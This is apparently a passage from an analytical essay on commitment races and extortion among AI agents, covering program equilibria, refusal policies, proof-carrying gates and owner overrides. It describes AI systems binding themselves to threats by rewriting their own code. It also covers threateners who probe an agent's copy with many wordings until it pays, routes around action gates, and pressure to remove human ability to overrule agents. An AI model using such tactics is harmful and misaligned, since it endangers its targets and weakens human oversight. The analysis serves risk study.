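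Tennenholtz proves a general result covering both cases, that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what the others couldn't prevent them from getting. Alice is guaranteed her $10,000 because Bob can't hurt her, but Bob has no guaranteed minimum because she can take everything from him. Any payment from zero to $10,000 is possible in equilibrium. In Christiano's example of a 1% group that can destroy the world, the group could end up with anything from 1% to 100%.

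If Bob had a button that could destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, there would also be equilibria in which she paid him up to $2,000. His restraint rules those out but leaves all the equilibria in which he pays.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to outcomes that require a shared lottery. Suppose two parents want custody of a child. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and they agree that one parent wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they don't. Either parent can guarantee an even chance by choosing at random, so they need no mediator.

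Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each commitment depend on the text of the other side's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds private information, which players reveal only if the other side has made suitable commitments. This could help agents that might otherwise fight because each misjudged how much the other stood to lose.

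None of this determines which equilibrium the two sides will reach. Kalai and colleagues expect a buyer and a seller who can talk to settle on the same contract. An extortionist and a target can talk too, but every dollar one gains comes from the other, so they may not settle on the same equilibrium.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that technology for making credible commitments would also make threats more credible, including threats to use AI-controlled weapons unless complicated demands are met. It could also make a criminal's promises more believable. In the earlier example of stolen files, proof that the gang would never publish the files after being paid would raise the value of its silence from $120,000 to $270,000.

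### Racing to commit

If both sides can commit, each has a reason to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and gives in to anyone whose threat is credible enough. It therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other side has done, since that knowledge might make it give in, but that is also when it knows least about what it should commit to.

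Two agents can end up at war this way even if both only want to punish bullies. In Kokotajlo's example, one regards any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. Suppose they have to divide $100, and the first values every dollar equally while the second's utility is the square root of its money. Nash's solution gives the first agent $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second $38.20. If each commits to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $104.87, and they fight over the extra $4.87.

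The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. If verifying a lock takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. They could add an escape clause that drops the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But anyone who saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

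People get into fewer such fights partly because they find it hard to make binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI system might be able to make that kind of threat binding by changing its own code. Kokotajlo also expects some AI systems to be harder to retaliate against than people, though he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

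*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the problem by committing before it simulated the other side. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The proposal might still keep a small overlap between demands, like the $4.87 above, from leading to disaster.

### Would capable agents simply refuse?

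Some decision theorists, including Yudkowsky, expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid extortion. Threatening someone makes sense only if they might give in. A capable agent understands that threateners try to predict its response, so it follows a policy of refusing. Threateners who predict this leave it alone.

Whether refusing protects a target depends largely on how well the threatener can predict the target's policy. Suppose Alice guesses Bob's policy correctly with probability x, threatens him only if she expects him to pay, and always carries out a refused threat. Bob loses $1,000 with probability x if his policy is to pay, and $10,000 with probability 1 − x if his policy is to refuse. Refusing is cheaper on average only if Alice is right more than 91% of the time. If she demands $4,750 instead of $1,000, that threshold falls to 68%.

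The theory behind this view is also controversial. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's published referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that their account is wrong and explains why it has had difficulty gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. One natural objection is that once Bob has received a threat, he can no longer prevent it and can only choose whether to lose $1,000 or $10,000. Someone who accepts this objection can still see the value of binding himself beforehand, and DiGiovanni notes that program equilibrium works for agents with a conventional decision theory.

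DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all bargain the same way. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories will expect different opponents. Agents may also gain enough power to face high-stakes disputes before they become very good at bargaining.

Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each agent will accept less than what it considers its fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than it would in the fair deal. Neither side then gains by demanding too much, and the two can usually reach a compromise that wastes some value but is still better than fighting. DiGiovanni objects that a misaligned AI might refuse to use the procedure if it expected its opponent to back down anyway. As with safe Pareto improvements, the AI might also worry that making conflict less destructive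 would lead its opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

Even if every agent refused threats, they would still need to agree on what counts as a threat. In the $100 example, each agent thinks it is the one refusing to be bullied.

### Can anyone check what an agent will do?

Tennenholtz's programs are a few lines long, so anyone can see what they will do. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and its behaviour can change with the wording of its instructions. Alice therefore couldn't tell from a published model whether Bob's agent will refuse her.

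Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by having the model write a short program that makes the decisions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read an opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other agent's program. An approximate reading may be enough for cooperation, but Bob's refusal in the example above requires Alice to be right 91% of the time.

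*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead verifies a gate outside the agent. For every action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with its contract. The gate is a small program that checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. In one example, an agent that books travel may spend at most $2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and share personal details only with the consulate. Nobody has to understand the agent's neural network, because the agent can't act without passing the gate.

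Such a gate can enforce a refusal by blocking payments, but because it only blocks actions, it can't force an agent to carry out a threat. Alice can get around this by starting a timer that presses the button by default and using a gate to block the command to stop it unless Bob has paid.

Bob's gate also needs a precise rule. "Pay only approved suppliers" is easy to check, but "never pay because of a threat" requires someone to define a threat. An extortionist could still get around the first rule by posing as an approved supplier or taking over a real one.

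Letting others inspect an agent creates another risk, because they may be able to run a copy of it. Suppose each wording of a demand has an independent 0.5% chance of making the agent pay. A threatener who privately tests 1,000 wordings has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The threatener could then use it against all the agent's clients at once, because they share the policy that gave the agent its reputation. A gate outside the agent would limit this danger.

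Keeping the agent's policy secret would make the agent harder to attack but might also stop it from deterring anyone. Kalai and colleagues report that economists disagree about whether an agent's instructions can affect a game if the other side can't see them. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that unseen instructions couldn't really change the equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that they could sometimes matter a lot.

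### Will the owner overrule the agent?

Alice doesn't have to persuade the agent if she can telephone Bob. He still stands to lose $10,000, and he can either tell the agent to pay or send the money himself. A hospital director whose patients are in danger would be under much more pressure than Bob.

A policy of refusing to pay can fail even if very few owners overrule their agents. In the earlier example of a cheap cyberattack, the attacker broke even when about 3% of victims paid. If every agent refused but 5% of owners overruled theirs and paid, the attacks would still be profitable.

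*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could credibly assure its adversaries that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The government could send costly signals of its intentions, or take steps that made trampling them difficult or impossible. Bob could do the equivalent of the second by putting his money where neither he nor his agent could get at it quickly. A 30-day delay on unusual payments would protect him against a threat with a one-week deadline, but Alice could respond by setting a deadline of more than 30 days.

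*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. This gives people an incentive to hand more control to AI agents, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Bob would want to be able to overrule his agent if it mistook a mortgage demand for extortion. A government would have even more reason to keep that power if a mistake could lead to war. But a threatener may expect a government that can overrule its agent to do so when enough lives are at stake.

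### Cheap threats and threateners who want the damage

AI agents could also make threats much cheaper. If the cost of preparing the cyberattack fell from $5,000 to $50 and the ransom stayed at $150,000, the attacker would break even if one victim in 3,000 paid. Agents that refused 99.9% of the time wouldn't deter the attacker.

The danger is greatest if AI makes real attacks easier to carry out, not just threats easier to send. An agent can send a million empty threats with little effort, but the targets lose almost nothing by ignoring them. Once people learn that most threats are empty, a threatener who can do real harm may have to prove it, which makes extortion harder again. By contrast, an attacker that has easily broken into a hospital's systems and can lock its files has the power to do harm before it sends a message.

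Some threateners might want the damage for its own sake. In the comments on his post about strategy-stealing, Christiano agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage over everyone else. Wei Dai gives the example of people who want to kill everyone to end suffering, and might build AI systems with that goal. For such a group k is negative, so a policy of refusal gives it no reason to hold back. The group is also giving a warning in Schelling's sense, so an agent that refuses only threats might not refuse its demands. Paying the group to wait could help it build a better weapon.

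### Stopping the minority

Christiano points out that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. A restrained group could do this without making threats, for example by seizing a weapon before anyone can use it.

This is much harder once the weapon is ready. Suppose the 1% group can destroy the world, and the majority is deciding whether to try to disarm it. If the attempt succeeds, the majority keeps its 99 points of influence, and if it fails, the group destroys everything. Agreeing to an even split would leave the majority with 50 points, so the attempt is better on average if its chance of success is above 51%. But if the group asks for only one point, agreeing leaves the majority with 98, and the attempt is better only if it is about 99% likely to succeed. A threatener can therefore protect itself by asking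 for little. If the majority expects the demands to continue until the sides are level, the required chance falls back to about 51%.

To have a good chance, the majority would have to find and disable every copy of the weapon before the group could react. This would be harder if the group had a device that goes off unless someone regularly resets it, or an AI system with copies on computers in many countries.

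Acting before the weapon exists is easier, but the majority still has to notice the danger and agree on who will deal with it. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, notes that small groups have less reason to help prevent a disaster, although they benefit as much as large ones. If the 99% consisted of 99 separate groups, each might wait for another to act. A majority with the power to disarm any minority could also abuse that power. Minorities that feared this would have a reason to arm themselves secretly and early, which would start another commitment race.

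### When refusal preserves shares

Refusal can keep shares where they are, with almost no losses, if the threatener learns of the policy before committing itself and believes that neither the agent nor its owner will pay. The threatener must also stand to lose something by carrying out the threat anyway, and both sides must agree on which demands are threats. These conditions are most plausible when the threatener is careful, its attack would use up a lot of its resources, and its target can make payment impossible.

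If the threatener carries out the threat, those who refused suffer damage instead of making a payment. The effect on shares then depends on how much the weapon can destroy. Suppose a group with a 1% share demands one percentage point from those who hold the other 99%, which would raise its share to 2%, and suppose it would lose nothing by using its weapon.

| Damage to the target, in points | What the target has left | Threatener's share afterwards |
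|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 49 | 2% |
| 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 0 | 100% |

If the weapon destroys less than 50 points, refusing leaves the threatener with a smaller share than if the target had paid, but the target may lose almost 50 times what it refused to pay. If the weapon destroys more than 50 points, refusing leaves the target with fewer resources and a smaller share than paying would have. A restrained group that plans to rely on refusal therefore also needs to limit the damage any one weapon can do, for example by keeping backups and spreading out what it owns.
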